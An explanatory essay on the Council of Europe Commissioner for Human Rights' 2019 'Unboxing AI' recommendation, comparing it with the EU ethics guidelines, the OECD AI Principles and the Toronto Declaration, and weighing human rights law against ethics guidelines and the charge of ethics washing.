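# The reception of "Unboxing AI" and its place among the AI principles of 2018 and 2019

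## What did "Unboxing AI" ask governments to do?

"Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect Human Rights" recommends how European governments should use and regulate AI. Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, published it in Strasbourg on 14 May 2019. It covers ten areas, from checking a system's effects on people's rights before a public body buys it to teaching the public what AI is. No government has to follow it. It came out a year after a coalition of rights groups issued the Toronto Declaration, and between the publication of an EU expert group's ethics guidelines and the OECD's AI Principles.

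Mijatović gave her reasons in the press release, the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019). Public authorities were increasingly using AI to judge people's personality or skills, to allocate resources and to make other decisions with serious consequences for those people. (The press release carries the date of 14 May. Witkowska (2019), in *Ad hoc committee issues recommendation on AI and human rights*, a note in a legal newsletter, gives 4 May, which is a mistake.)

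### The Commissioner's powers

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that ten states founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, which is smaller, though people often confuse the two. The Council had 47 member states in 2019 and has had 46 since it expelled Russia in 2022. Its central treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, binds every member. A person who has exhausted the legal remedies within a member state can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights, and the state must comply with the judgment.

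The Commissioner has no such power. The Council of Europe (1999) created the office through Resolution (99) 50, which describes it as "a non-judicial institution" that works independently and impartially. A Commissioner may advise governments, contact them directly, point out shortcomings in their law and practice, and issue recommendations, opinions and reports. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly elects the Commissioner for a single six-year term, so a Commissioner doesn't need to please governments to keep the post. Mijatović took office in April 2018. Michael O'Flaherty was Commissioner when the Council of Europe's *The human line* (2025) was published.

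The same resolution bars the Commissioner from taking up individual complaints and from doing the work of the Court. The Commissioner can help a state fix a shortcoming only if that state agrees. The Commissioner does, however, have the right to intervene as a third party in cases before the Court, according to the Council of Europe's page about the mandate.

States must supply information when the Commissioner requests it, but under Article 5 of the resolution these requests may not become a "general reporting system for member States". The Commissioner therefore has to investigate to learn whether 47 governments have followed a recommendation such as "Unboxing AI".

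Lawyers call a text of this kind soft law, meaning guidance, principles or recommendations that no court can enforce as such. The Council of Europe likewise distinguishes its treaties, such as Convention 108 on personal data, from its "standards of non-binding nature". Soft law also varies in authority. A recommendation from the Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, has those governments' agreement behind it, whereas "Unboxing AI" had only the authority of Mijatović's office.

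The Recommendation is not binding, but parts of it restate binding law, so a state that ignores it may well violate the Convention.

### Who wrote it, and from what

Mijatović had help from Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully of the Digital Freedom Fund, an organisation that supports court cases about digital rights in Europe. She also thanked them in the follow-up, the Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023). Campaigners contributed as well. In *AI systems should respect freedom of assembly and association* (2019), a statement reprinted by Civic Space Watch, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) said that it had "engaged in the drafting process" and that the Commissioner had taken up all of its proposals on the freedom of civil society. ECNL is an interested party, but its account suggests that the drafters were listening to rights groups.

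Much of the content of "Unboxing AI" had already appeared in *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*, a Council of Europe comment that Mijatović wrote in July 2018. She started from the case law of the European Court, asked states to make companies uphold human rights standards, and called for "AI literacy". She also wanted states to equip national human rights structures (ombudsman offices, equality bodies and national human rights institutions) to deal with new kinds of discrimination.

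The Recommendation draws on several other texts from the years just before it:

- an expert study of December 2017 on algorithms and human rights, and a Committee of Ministers declaration of February 2019 on the power of algorithms to manipulate people, both of which appear in the reading list of EuroDIG's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019), a conference page;
- the ethical charter on AI in the courts that the organisation's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted in December 2018;
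- a 2018 report to the UN General Assembly by David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, who urged states to develop AI in keeping with human rights standards, according to Digital Watch's *UN Special Rapporteur explores AI implications for human rights*.

### The ten steps

The table below summarizes the steps. The right-hand column is a rough guide to the law that already supported each one in 2019.

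| Step | What the Commissioner wanted from states | Existing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Human rights impact assessment | Assess the AI systems that public authorities buy, build or use | Data protection law required a narrower check, on personal data |
| 2. Public consultation | Consult at least at the purchase stage and during the assessment | Little |
| 3. Private sector | Make companies respect human rights standards | The state's duty to protect people from private parties |
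| 4. Information and transparency | Tell people when AI plays a part in decisions that seriously affect them | Partly data protection law |
| 5. Independent oversight | Have independent bodies watch systems throughout their life | Partly data protection law |
| 6. Non-discrimination and equality | Prevent discriminatory effects, especially on groups already at risk | Article 14 of the Convention |
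| 7. Data protection and privacy | Keep the use of personal data within human rights limits | Article 8 of the Convention; Convention 108 |
| 8. Expression, assembly, association, work | Guard these freedoms against AI's side effects and prepare for lost jobs | Articles 10 and 11; for work, the European Social Charter |
| 9. Remedies | Give people a way to challenge harm and obtain redress | Article 13 of the Convention |
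| 10. AI literacy | Train officials, judges and police, and educate the public | Little |

Some of these steps are stricter than their titles suggest. Under the fourth step, authorities should not use a system that cannot be held to proper standards of transparency and accountability. Under the ninth, a person or an organisation must always answer for a violation, even if no human directly ordered the act that caused it, so an agency could not defend itself by blaming the software.

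### How the impact assessment works

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured review of how a system may affect people's rights, done before and during its use. It is the most detailed part of the Recommendation. Suppose, for example, that a city's welfare office wants software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud.

"Unboxing AI" asks states to start by passing a law that requires public bodies to assess the software they use. Each body must itself assess the software before signing a contract, considering its purpose, where and how widely staff will use it, and which rights it could affect. It must also examine how staff will collect the input data and how they are likely to act on a high score. Systems already in use need the same assessment.

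Next, an independent oversight body, or an outside researcher or auditor with the right expertise, reviews the system for risks that the office missed or ignored. The office then publishes the results, including the reviewer's findings.

If the office finds a real risk of a human rights violation, it must set out how it will prevent or reduce that risk. It must suspend software that is already running until those safeguards are in place, and it must not use the software if no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. It must repeat the assessment over the system's life because both the software and its surroundings change.

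Companies that sell such software often treat its workings as a trade secret. The last rule bars a public authority from buying from a vendor that will not waive its secrecy claims, if those claims block the assessment or its publication. This is probably the cleverest part of the scheme, because it needs no new power over companies.

One weakness is that the body that wants the software makes the first judgment about risk, so much depends on the outside reviewer. Another is that "real risk" is a matter of judgment, and a welfare office with a backlog of claims has good reason to understate it. Human rights law offers a method that the Council of Europe later spelled out, which narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it. The method is to ask whether the law allows the measure, whether it serves a legitimate aim, and whether the remaining risks are necessary and proportionate to that aim.

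### Which duties already bound states

In the press release, Mijatović placed the text within the "existing universal, binding and actionable framework" of international human rights law. That description is accurate for the rights themselves but less accurate for the procedures, and Article 8 of the Convention illustrates this difference.

Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a few listed aims, such as public safety or the country's economic wellbeing. If the welfare office searches claimants' personal data to produce its fraud scores, it probably already has to pass that test, regardless of any recommendation on AI.

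States also have positive obligations, meaning that they must sometimes act to protect private life, even between private parties. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) traces these obligations to a 1979 judgment. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the Court held Finland responsible because its law gave the police no means of making an internet provider identify who had placed a sexual advertisement online in the name of a twelve-year-old boy. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer, a private company, had read his messages and dismissed him. The reasoning in these cases extends easily to a company that profiles its staff or customers with software, although neither case involved AI.

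The duty to provide a remedy is just as old, since Article 13 of the Convention requires one. In her 2018 comment for the Council of Europe, Mijatović pointed to case law under which people must be able to challenge intrusions into their private life and unlawful surveillance.

The European Convention on Human Rights mostly leaves the choice of method open. When a state has to protect people from one another, how it does so falls in principle within its "margin of appreciation", the European Court of Human Rights' term for the room it leaves to national authorities. In deciding whether a positive obligation exists at all, the Court also considers whether the supposed duty is narrow and precise or broad and indeterminate. A claimant could therefore win there because a fraud-scoring system violated her privacy, but she would have a much harder time winning because the city had skipped an external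 review or failed to consult the public.

So the compulsory HRIA for every kind of right, the outside review, the publication of results, the consultation at the purchase stage and the rule on secretive vendors were proposals in 2019. The case for them rests mainly on timing. The Court hears a complaint years after the harm, from someone who has discovered it and has the stamina to litigate. Others may never learn that an algorithm has marked them down. An assessment before purchase may catch the problem while it is still easy to fix.

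### Companies and due diligence

The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so nobody can sue a company in the European Court of Human Rights. Mijatović therefore had to reach AI companies through governments. Three months before the Recommendation, she said in a speech in Helsinki that the existing framework must apply to public bodies and "the private sector alike" (Mijatović, 2019, *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights*). According to the Council of Europe's annual report on her work, she also told the audience that states have a duty to ensure that companies which design, develop or use AI do not violate human rights standards.

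The third step of the Recommendation is modeled on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, and companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights. Companies meet this responsibility through human rights due diligence. They look for harm that they cause, contribute to, or are linked to through their business relationships, act on what they find, check whether the action worked, and report on how they dealt with the problem.

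An impact assessment is one part of this process. Due diligence is ongoing and covers the whole business, whereas an HRIA in the Commissioner's scheme covers a particular system used by a particular authority. Their legal status also differs. The Guiding Principles are themselves soft law, so a company that skips due diligence breaks the law only if its own country has made it mandatory.

### Where the text stops short

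"Unboxing AI" ends with a checklist that sorts the advice for each area into things to do and things not to do. An official with no legal training could use it. For example, the advice is to assess a system before acquiring it and not to buy from a vendor who won't lift the secrecy. ECNL praised the checklist as "user-friendly" in a statement reproduced on Civic Space Watch. Because the checklist is so simple, it gives little help where two rights conflict.

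In her 2018 comment, Mijatović had warned that facial recognition could become "a weapon to control people". In the Recommendation, she asked states to regulate it strictly, with legislation that sets clear limits on its use and with openness towards the public. She did not, however, ask for a ban, even on live scanning of crowds, and she left each state to decide the limits.

The other gap is in who has to do what. According to the Council of Europe's annual report, the principles concern anyone who significantly influences an AI system, directly or indirectly. But the detailed obligations, above all the HRIA, which can lead to a system being halted, fall on public authorities. A welfare office that scores claimants for fraud has to assess the software, publish the results and perhaps switch it off. A bank that uses much the same software to score the same people for a loan faces only the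 general call for due diligence and any rules its government bases on it.

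## How does it differ from the EU guidelines, the OECD Principles and the Toronto Declaration?

Mijatović's Recommendation differs from the other three texts mainly in its audience and in how precisely it specifies when that audience should stop. It addresses governments that buy and regulate AI. The EU expert group's guidelines address the people who build and run AI systems. The OECD Principles are partly for those same people and partly for the member governments that wrote them, as makers of economic policy. The Toronto Declaration, written by campaigners, addresses both states and companies. The values in the four texts overlap far more than the labels "ethics" and "human rights" suggest.

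### The Toronto Declaration

The Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, is the oldest of the four. Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, published it on 16 May 2018 at RightsCon, a yearly conference on technology and human rights, held that year in Toronto. Staff of the two groups led the drafting, and more than 30 experts worked on the text in a single day just before the launch, according to Access Now (2018).

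The Toronto Declaration is narrower than "Unboxing AI". It focuses on machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) and on the right to equality, though it says that many of its norms also apply to other AI and other rights. Its definition of discrimination comes from the UN Human Rights Committee and covers any distinction on grounds such as race or sex that has "the purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The word "effect" matters because a model can put a group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

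States must investigate a system for such risks before they acquire it, where possible, and throughout its life. Impact assessments are only one thing that this "may include", whereas Mijatović's scheme would have a law require them.

The Toronto Declaration is stricter on companies than the Recommendation. It addresses them directly instead of through governments, because a company's responsibility to respect human rights "exists independently of state obligations". It says developers should look for discriminatory outcomes, correct the model or the data, submit systems with a significant risk of abuse to outside auditors, and disclose the risks they have found. If the risk is too high or impossible to reduce, they should not deploy the system in that setting. This would cover a bank that scores loan applicants, a case the Recommendation leaves largely to national rules. However, nobody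 enforces the Declaration, since no government adopted it and the two campaign groups behind it cannot bind anyone.

### The EU guidelines

The European Commission, which is the EU's executive and is separate from the Council of Europe's Commissioner, set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions, and consumer and rights groups. They published a draft in December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

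Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the members had nine months and had to agree by consensus. They argued until the last hour of their last meeting about whether human-level AI belonged among the risks.

They agreed that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. From there the Guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete:

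- **Four principles:** respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and what it is for).
- **Seven requirements:** human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; accountability.
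- **An assessment list:** questions under each requirement that a developer or user of AI can work through. More than 350 participants tried it out before the group released the final version in July 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

The EU Guidelines are voluntary, but under them work on a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. They also treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to trade-offs. However, the developer or user judges whether a trade-off is acceptable, and nobody has to review that judgment.

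In June 2019 the same experts published a second report, with advice for EU institutions and member states. They recommended exploring binding rules, including compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. This report is arguably the fairer comparison with "Unboxing AI", since both give advice to governments.

### The OECD Principles

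The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that work together on economic policy. Its Council adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019, eight days after Mijatović published "Unboxing AI". The principles are part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts had met four times to scope the principles.

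The first half of the OECD Principles sets out five principles for everyone involved with AI: inclusive growth and wellbeing; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness and safety; and accountability. The second half advises governments to invest in research, support access to data and computing, adapt their rules, prepare workers for change, and cooperate across borders. One aim of adapting the rules is to "encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". "Unboxing AI" has no corresponding advice on investment or competition in its ten steps.

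OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD treats them as a political commitment and expects the countries that sign up to do their best to follow them. That gives the Principles a kind of authority that "Unboxing AI" never had. By Smuha's count, 42 countries adopted them in 2019, including all 36 OECD members at the time. The G20 then welcomed principles drawn from them, which brought in China and Russia. By May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the EU, according to *The OECD Reacts to Rapid Tech Advancements with Revised AI Principles* (2024). The EU joined late. A Council of the European Union note from that April, *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records that the Commission intended to declare adherence.

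The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system so that it clearly covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added passages on disinformation, misuse and the environment, and asked for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The table and the example below use the current wording.

### The four texts compared

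| | The Recommendation | EU guidelines | OECD Principles | Toronto Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author | The Commissioner | 52 experts chosen by the European Commission | Member governments, from an expert draft | Amnesty International and Access Now, with outside experts |
| Addressee | Governments | Those who develop, deploy or use AI professionally | Governments and everyone active in AI | States and companies |
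| Basis | Human rights law | Ethics built on fundamental rights | Economic policy, with human rights among its values | Human rights law |
| Rights covered | Human rights generally | Fundamental rights generally | A list of values, including equality, privacy and labour rights | Mainly equality and non-discrimination |
| Duties on companies | Due diligence, which states should secure | Seven requirements, all voluntary | Transparency, traceability and risk management, all voluntary | Due diligence, disclosure, outside audits of risky systems |
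| Oversight | Independent bodies | Human oversight, self-assessment, auditability | Human oversight "appropriate to the context" | Independent bodies, including courts when necessary |
| Remedy | Someone must always answer for a violation | Redress, as part of accountability | Information that lets people challenge an output | Compensation, sanctions, guarantees against repetition |
| When a system must not be used | No safeguard reduces the risk enough, or secrecy blocks the assessment | No ethically acceptable trade-off exists | No such point; people must be able to shut a harmful system down | It discriminates, or it is a "black box" in a high-risk setting |

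The texts differ most clearly in the last row. Under the OECD Principles, adherents should make sure that someone can switch a system off, but the Principles do not specify when anyone must do so.

### A city buys housing software

Suppose a city wants software to rank applicants for social housing. The vendor has trained it on old tenancy records, and it marks people down if they resemble past tenants who fell behind on rent. Officials worry that this will push single mothers and recent immigrants to the bottom of the list. They ask how the ranking works, and the vendor says it is a trade secret.

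Under Mijatović's rule, the city must not buy from a vendor whose secrecy blocks the impact assessment or its publication. The rule doesn't specify how much detail the published assessment needs.

A city that followed the Toronto Declaration would probably reach the same result for different reasons. The Declaration has no rule on trade secrets, but it lists housing among the areas where public use of machine learning may carry a high risk of discrimination, and it says states should not use black box systems at all in high-risk contexts. The city must also require the vendor to carry out human rights due diligence and account for it publicly. The two documents differ if the vendor offers to open the system to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. That would make the software auditable, which may be enough under the Declaration, although the city would still have to explain clearly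 how the software reaches its decisions. Under the Recommendation, the audit would not be enough if the agreement kept the auditor's findings from the public.

Under the EU guidelines, the city and the vendor would each work through the assessment list, asking whether the data are biased, whether they can explain a ranking to the person concerned, and whether that person can seek redress. An independent auditor should be able to examine a system that affects fundamental rights, but the vendor does not always have to make its intellectual property public. The experts gave no instruction to a buyer whose vendor refuses an audit. A conscientious official would probably conclude that the software fails the transparency and accountability requirements, but a less careful one could fill in the list and still sign the contract.

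The OECD Principles give the vendor the most room to withhold information. Those who run the system should provide plain information on its data and logic, but only "where feasible and useful", and the vendor will argue that it is not feasible. The vendor could add that the Principles list intellectual property among the things AI can put at risk. The city has a better argument in the next clause, under which people harmed by a system should receive information that lets them challenge its output. That clause does not repeat "where feasible", although the general phrase "appropriate to the context" still applies. The Principles do not cover purchasing, who checks the software, or when to reject it.

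Suppose the software has ranked a woman last. Under the Declaration, the state owes her an effective remedy if this was discrimination, possibly including compensation. Under the Recommendation, the city is accountable for the result and cannot shift the blame to the vendor. The OECD text calls for giving her the information she needs to challenge the ranking but doesn't specify who would hear the challenge. Because all four documents are soft law, she would have to rely in court on equality law, data protection law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

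### Ethics and rights in the same texts

The EU guidelines and the OECD Principles also draw on human rights, so the four texts do not divide into two on ethics and two on rights. The EU experts based their four ethical principles on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. Smuha explains that this helped 52 people with very different views find common ground. The OECD's second principle is respect for the rule of law and human rights, and the preamble to the OECD Principles cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

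The Toronto Declaration, in turn, overlaps with ethics frameworks. Its drafters hoped that human rights law would provide "solid foundations for developing ethical frameworks". Access Now's launch statement even promoted the Declaration as a "global ethics framework that is legally binding", although only the law behind it is binding.

The texts overlap partly because some of the same people worked on several of them. The Toronto Declaration's *Authors* page lists Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now among the lead drafters, and she also sat on the EU expert group. Several members of that group and the European Commission also belonged to the OECD's expert group, which Smuha gives as the reason the EU guidelines and the OECD Principles converge. Both use the term "trustworthy AI".

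The definition of an AI system in "Unboxing AI" closely resembles the one that the OECD adopted in 2019. In both, a machine-based system produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The OECD's digital policy committee approved its draft in March 2019, two months before Mijatović published, so her drafters could have borrowed from it, though the dates don't prove that they did.

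The resemblance to the Toronto Declaration is just as close. The three adjectives in Mijatović's press release, "universal, binding and actionable", appear in the same order in the Declaration's preamble. Her advice against systems that escape proper standards of transparency and accountability nearly matches the Declaration's rule on black boxes. Her drafters worked with rights groups and had probably read it. But Amnesty and Access Now have reworded the preamble at some point. A copy of *The Toronto Declaration* on the Internet Governance Forum's website opens differently and puts the word "ethics" in quotation marks. The shared phrase alone therefore can't show who wrote it first.

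The four texts differ less in their values than in the duties they attach to them. All four include a right to equality, but only "Unboxing AI" and the Toronto Declaration turn it into instructions clear enough to tell when a public buyer has broken them.

### How the three were received

Rights and consumer groups gave the EU guidelines qualified support. On the day of publication, three members of the expert group issued a joint statement: Access Now, the consumer organisation BEUC, and ANEC, which represents consumers in the setting of technical standards. In the BEUC release, *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), they backed the text, but Ursula Pachl of BEUC objected that "Ethics are not enforceable protections." The groups asked for a review of existing law, updates where it fell short, and new consumer rights.

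Access Now was harsher when it wrote alone. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Hidvégi and Daniel Leufer praised the decision to base the principles on fundamental rights, which they thought would make the principles easier to turn into law. But they called the process "misguided from the start", because the Commission had appointed mostly business representatives and only a handful of people from civil society. They also complained that the Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust but omit the legal part. They wanted the EU to set red lines by forbidding some uses of AI.

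Smuha, who coordinated the work she is defending, answers both complaints. On the group's membership, she points out that the consensus rule kept any one bloc from imposing its views, that the sharpest disputes often did not divide business from civil society, and that every member signed despite having the right to dissent. This is a good reply to the charge that companies outvoted everyone else, but a weaker one to the charge that they had too much influence, because a consensus rule also lets any large group hold out against wording it dislikes. On the law, she replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidance and that the group took up regulation in its second report. That seems fair to the experts, but the complaint then applies to the Commission instead.

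The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the practical nature of the Guidelines.

Many governments adopted the OECD Principles, and Amnesty International called the OECD's work on AI "welcome". The main reservation was that the principles are vague. Smuha found them "relatively abstract" and wondered whether and how the countries that had adopted them would carry them out. The OECD's own five-year review, in 2024, concluded that adherents were implementing the principles and that they were a useful reference for national policy, but that some provisions needed clarifying.

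The Toronto Declaration had the opposite reception. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it at once, and many other civil society groups followed. A press report from the time, which the German Chapter of the ACM reprinted as *The Toronto Declaration*, noted that it was not legally binding and that it was unclear how its principles would work in practice. Companies did not endorse it. Some large technology firms had sent people to the drafting session, where they influenced the wording (Access Now's launch statement mentions only civil society, the public sector and academia), but a year later Amnesty International wrote that even these firms had "shied away from publicly endorsing it".

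The two reasons company representatives gave Amnesty were that the Declaration read as if angry people had written it and that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable". Amnesty is the only source for these remarks and does not name the firms. If the second remark is accurate, at least one company thought the Declaration was specific enough for critics to judge the company's conduct against it.

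## Should AI be governed by human rights law or by ethics guidelines?

AI needs both human rights law and ethics guidelines. When a public authority uses AI, human rights law protects people better than guidelines do, because a court can make the authority stop. When a private company uses it, human rights law applies only indirectly, so its advantage is much smaller. Most participants in the 2018 and 2019 debate also wanted both, but they disagreed about which should come first and whether companies were promoting ethics to avoid legal regulation.

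### The case for human rights law

Mijatović and most campaigners sided with human rights law. One of the fullest statements of their case is *Governance with teeth* (2019), published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 in the same month as the EU guidelines. Under human rights law, the group argues, rights holders can demand something and duty bearers owe it to them, whereas a statement that AI should be fair specifies neither.

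Governments have also agreed on what the rights are. Berthet, in OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?*, contrasts this with fairness, which means different things to different people. Google acknowledges in its AI principles that the line between fair and unfair bias varies between cultures, so a company could choose whichever definition its product already meets. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* adds that AI ethicists often discuss fairness as if it were a new problem, although courts have already interpreted it in concrete cases.

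Suppose the police want to scan faces outside a football stadium. Engineers can test whether the software is equally accurate for black and white fans, and if it is, the system is fair by one common definition. ARTICLE 19 objects that this doesn't settle whether the police should scan the crowd at all. Human rights law requires them to answer that question. Berthet points to the tests of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality, which courts have long applied to restrictions on privacy. If two officers at the gate could catch the same suspects, the scanning would probably fail the necessity test, however accurate it is.

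Human rights law also entitles victims to a remedy. ARTICLE 19 complained that most ethics initiatives had no independent oversight and gave people no way to challenge a company that broke its own principles. It cited an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software engineers to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and observed no effect on their work. Amnesty International pointed to Google, whose AI principles did not stop its work on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Protests by employees and rights groups seem to have stopped it. Amnesty mentioned Microsoft as an exception because it turned down two facial recognition contracts over human rights concerns.

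Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng argued in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) that transparency alone was not enough, and that human rights law already provided a way to assess harm over the whole life of an algorithm, from conception to deployment. In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards were in place.

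The case for human rights law is weaker for companies than its supporters tend to admit. ARTICLE 19 wants to make up for the lack of enforcement in ethics guidelines with a mechanism drawn from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but those principles are also soft law. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, notes that businesses have no binding duties under international human rights law. Unless national law imposes such duties, a bank customer who demands due diligence has no more legal backing than one who appeals to ethics.

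### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethics statements to look responsible while avoiding binding rules or real change. ARTICLE 19 credits the term to Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, but Wagner credits Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018.

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then in a scandal over receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. She blamed the British government for that.

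Wagner is just as hard on the European Commission. It planned to base its ethics guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asks why it didn't simply call for those rights to apply to digital technology. Once officials turn a right into an ethical principle, he argues, it becomes a "potential" right. Nobody can claim it in court, and the Commission will probably make it binding only after companies have violated it often and publicly. (There is a partial answer to this. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so against most companies there was little to enforce directly.)

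Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made the same charge from inside the EU expert group. In slides from March 2019, three weeks before the guidelines came out, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

His main evidence was the loss of the "red lines". According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for listing things Europe should never do with AI. After holding workshops, they named several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then successfully pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. After the document was published, Metzinger described the ethics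 debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

The deletion is well attested. Ursula Pachl of BEUC gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account, and the head of Digitaleurope, the industry lobby whose role Pachl singled out, declined to comment. The motive is harder to establish. Companies and their lobbyists made up exactly half of the group, but they were not behind every cut. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or independent, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over it.

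The guidelines also did not prevent regulation in the end. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places, both of which are close to items on Metzinger's list. The bans took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines. This is consistent with Metzinger's theory of delay, but EU legislation is often slow anyway.

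Metzinger objected to industry's control of the debate, not to ethics itself. He called the EU guidelines the best in the world on their subject, and Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes his praise for their "legal anchoring in European fundamental values". But in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he warned that technology firms were funding academic work to delay regulation, and he urged universities to take back the discussion.

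The next year, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the expert group, criticised the Commission's White Paper on AI in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. According to Peschl's summary, they found the ethical dimension almost absent. Speaking to Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger still called Europe's basic idea "goldrichtig" (exactly right).

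Wagner, too, wanted to separate serious ethics from the other kind. He proposed six minimum criteria:

- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake in the technology;
- independent oversight from outside;
- openness about why the organisation took its decisions;
- a stable list of standards, with plausible reasons for choosing them;
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights;
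- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict.

He also applies these to rights-based frameworks, which is useful because mentioning human rights doesn't by itself make a text serious. The Recommendation does fairly well because it asks public authorities for consultation, independent oversight and published assessments, and Mijatović tied it to existing law. Google's ethics board did badly. The company dissolved it within days in 2019, which Amnesty blamed partly on a lack of consultation.

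### The case for ethics

According to paragraph 40 of the EU guidelines, which Access Now quotes, ethical reflection can help developers decide which of the technically possible uses of a system are worth pursuing, even after they have complied with enforceable rights. For example, the law may allow a developer to make a chatbot for lonely people as hard to leave as possible, but the developer may still decide against it.

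Access Now replied that such reflection has its place "only after we have ticked all the boxes" for legal and human rights compliance. Paragraph 40 also starts from compliance, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Access Now feared that governments would stop at reflection and never move on to the law.

Ethics can also require more than human rights do. Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* points out that human rights cover property and basic needs but largely leave open how much inequality a society should accept. If AI made a few people very rich and left everyone else with a decent minimum, it might violate nobody's rights, but many people would still object. ARTICLE 19 concedes the general point, calling human rights a minimum requirement and saying that a rights-based approach would benefit from goals beyond it. Amnesty also approves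 of using ethics to raise standards, but complains that companies were using it to lower them.

The same Global Solutions Initiative essay questions how clear rights are. Suppose a city warns people that it will collect data about them in a public square but doesn't ask for their consent. Human rights law forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, and reasonable people can disagree about whether this is arbitrary. Courts can eventually settle the question, but the city has to decide before then.

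Then there is speed. The EU experts wrote their guidelines in nine months. The UN body drafting a binding treaty on business and human rights began work in 2014, and in 2022 Lane still thought adoption "a fairly distant prospect". Lane also found that no human rights treaty expressly mentioned AI. (The Council of Europe opened one on AI for signature in 2024.)

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti thinks some critics of ethics washing went too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she agrees that companies were using ethics as a cover, but objects to "ethics bashing", which reduces ethics to company boards and codes and then dismisses it. She sees moral philosophy as a way to evaluate competing policies, including self-regulation. That seems right, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with ethics washing without doing some ethics. But her argument is a defence of moral philosophy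 and does little to support voluntary guidelines as such.

Smuha, who had coordinated the EU expert group, later defended human rights as the moral compass for AI. In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2021), she addresses the complaints that rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow in scope and too abstract. She rejects all four as reasons to give up on rights, but she also wants people to put a rights-based approach into practice instead of merely calling for one. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022), Su weighs the law's authority over contested terms such as fairness against the criticism that it is ineffective.

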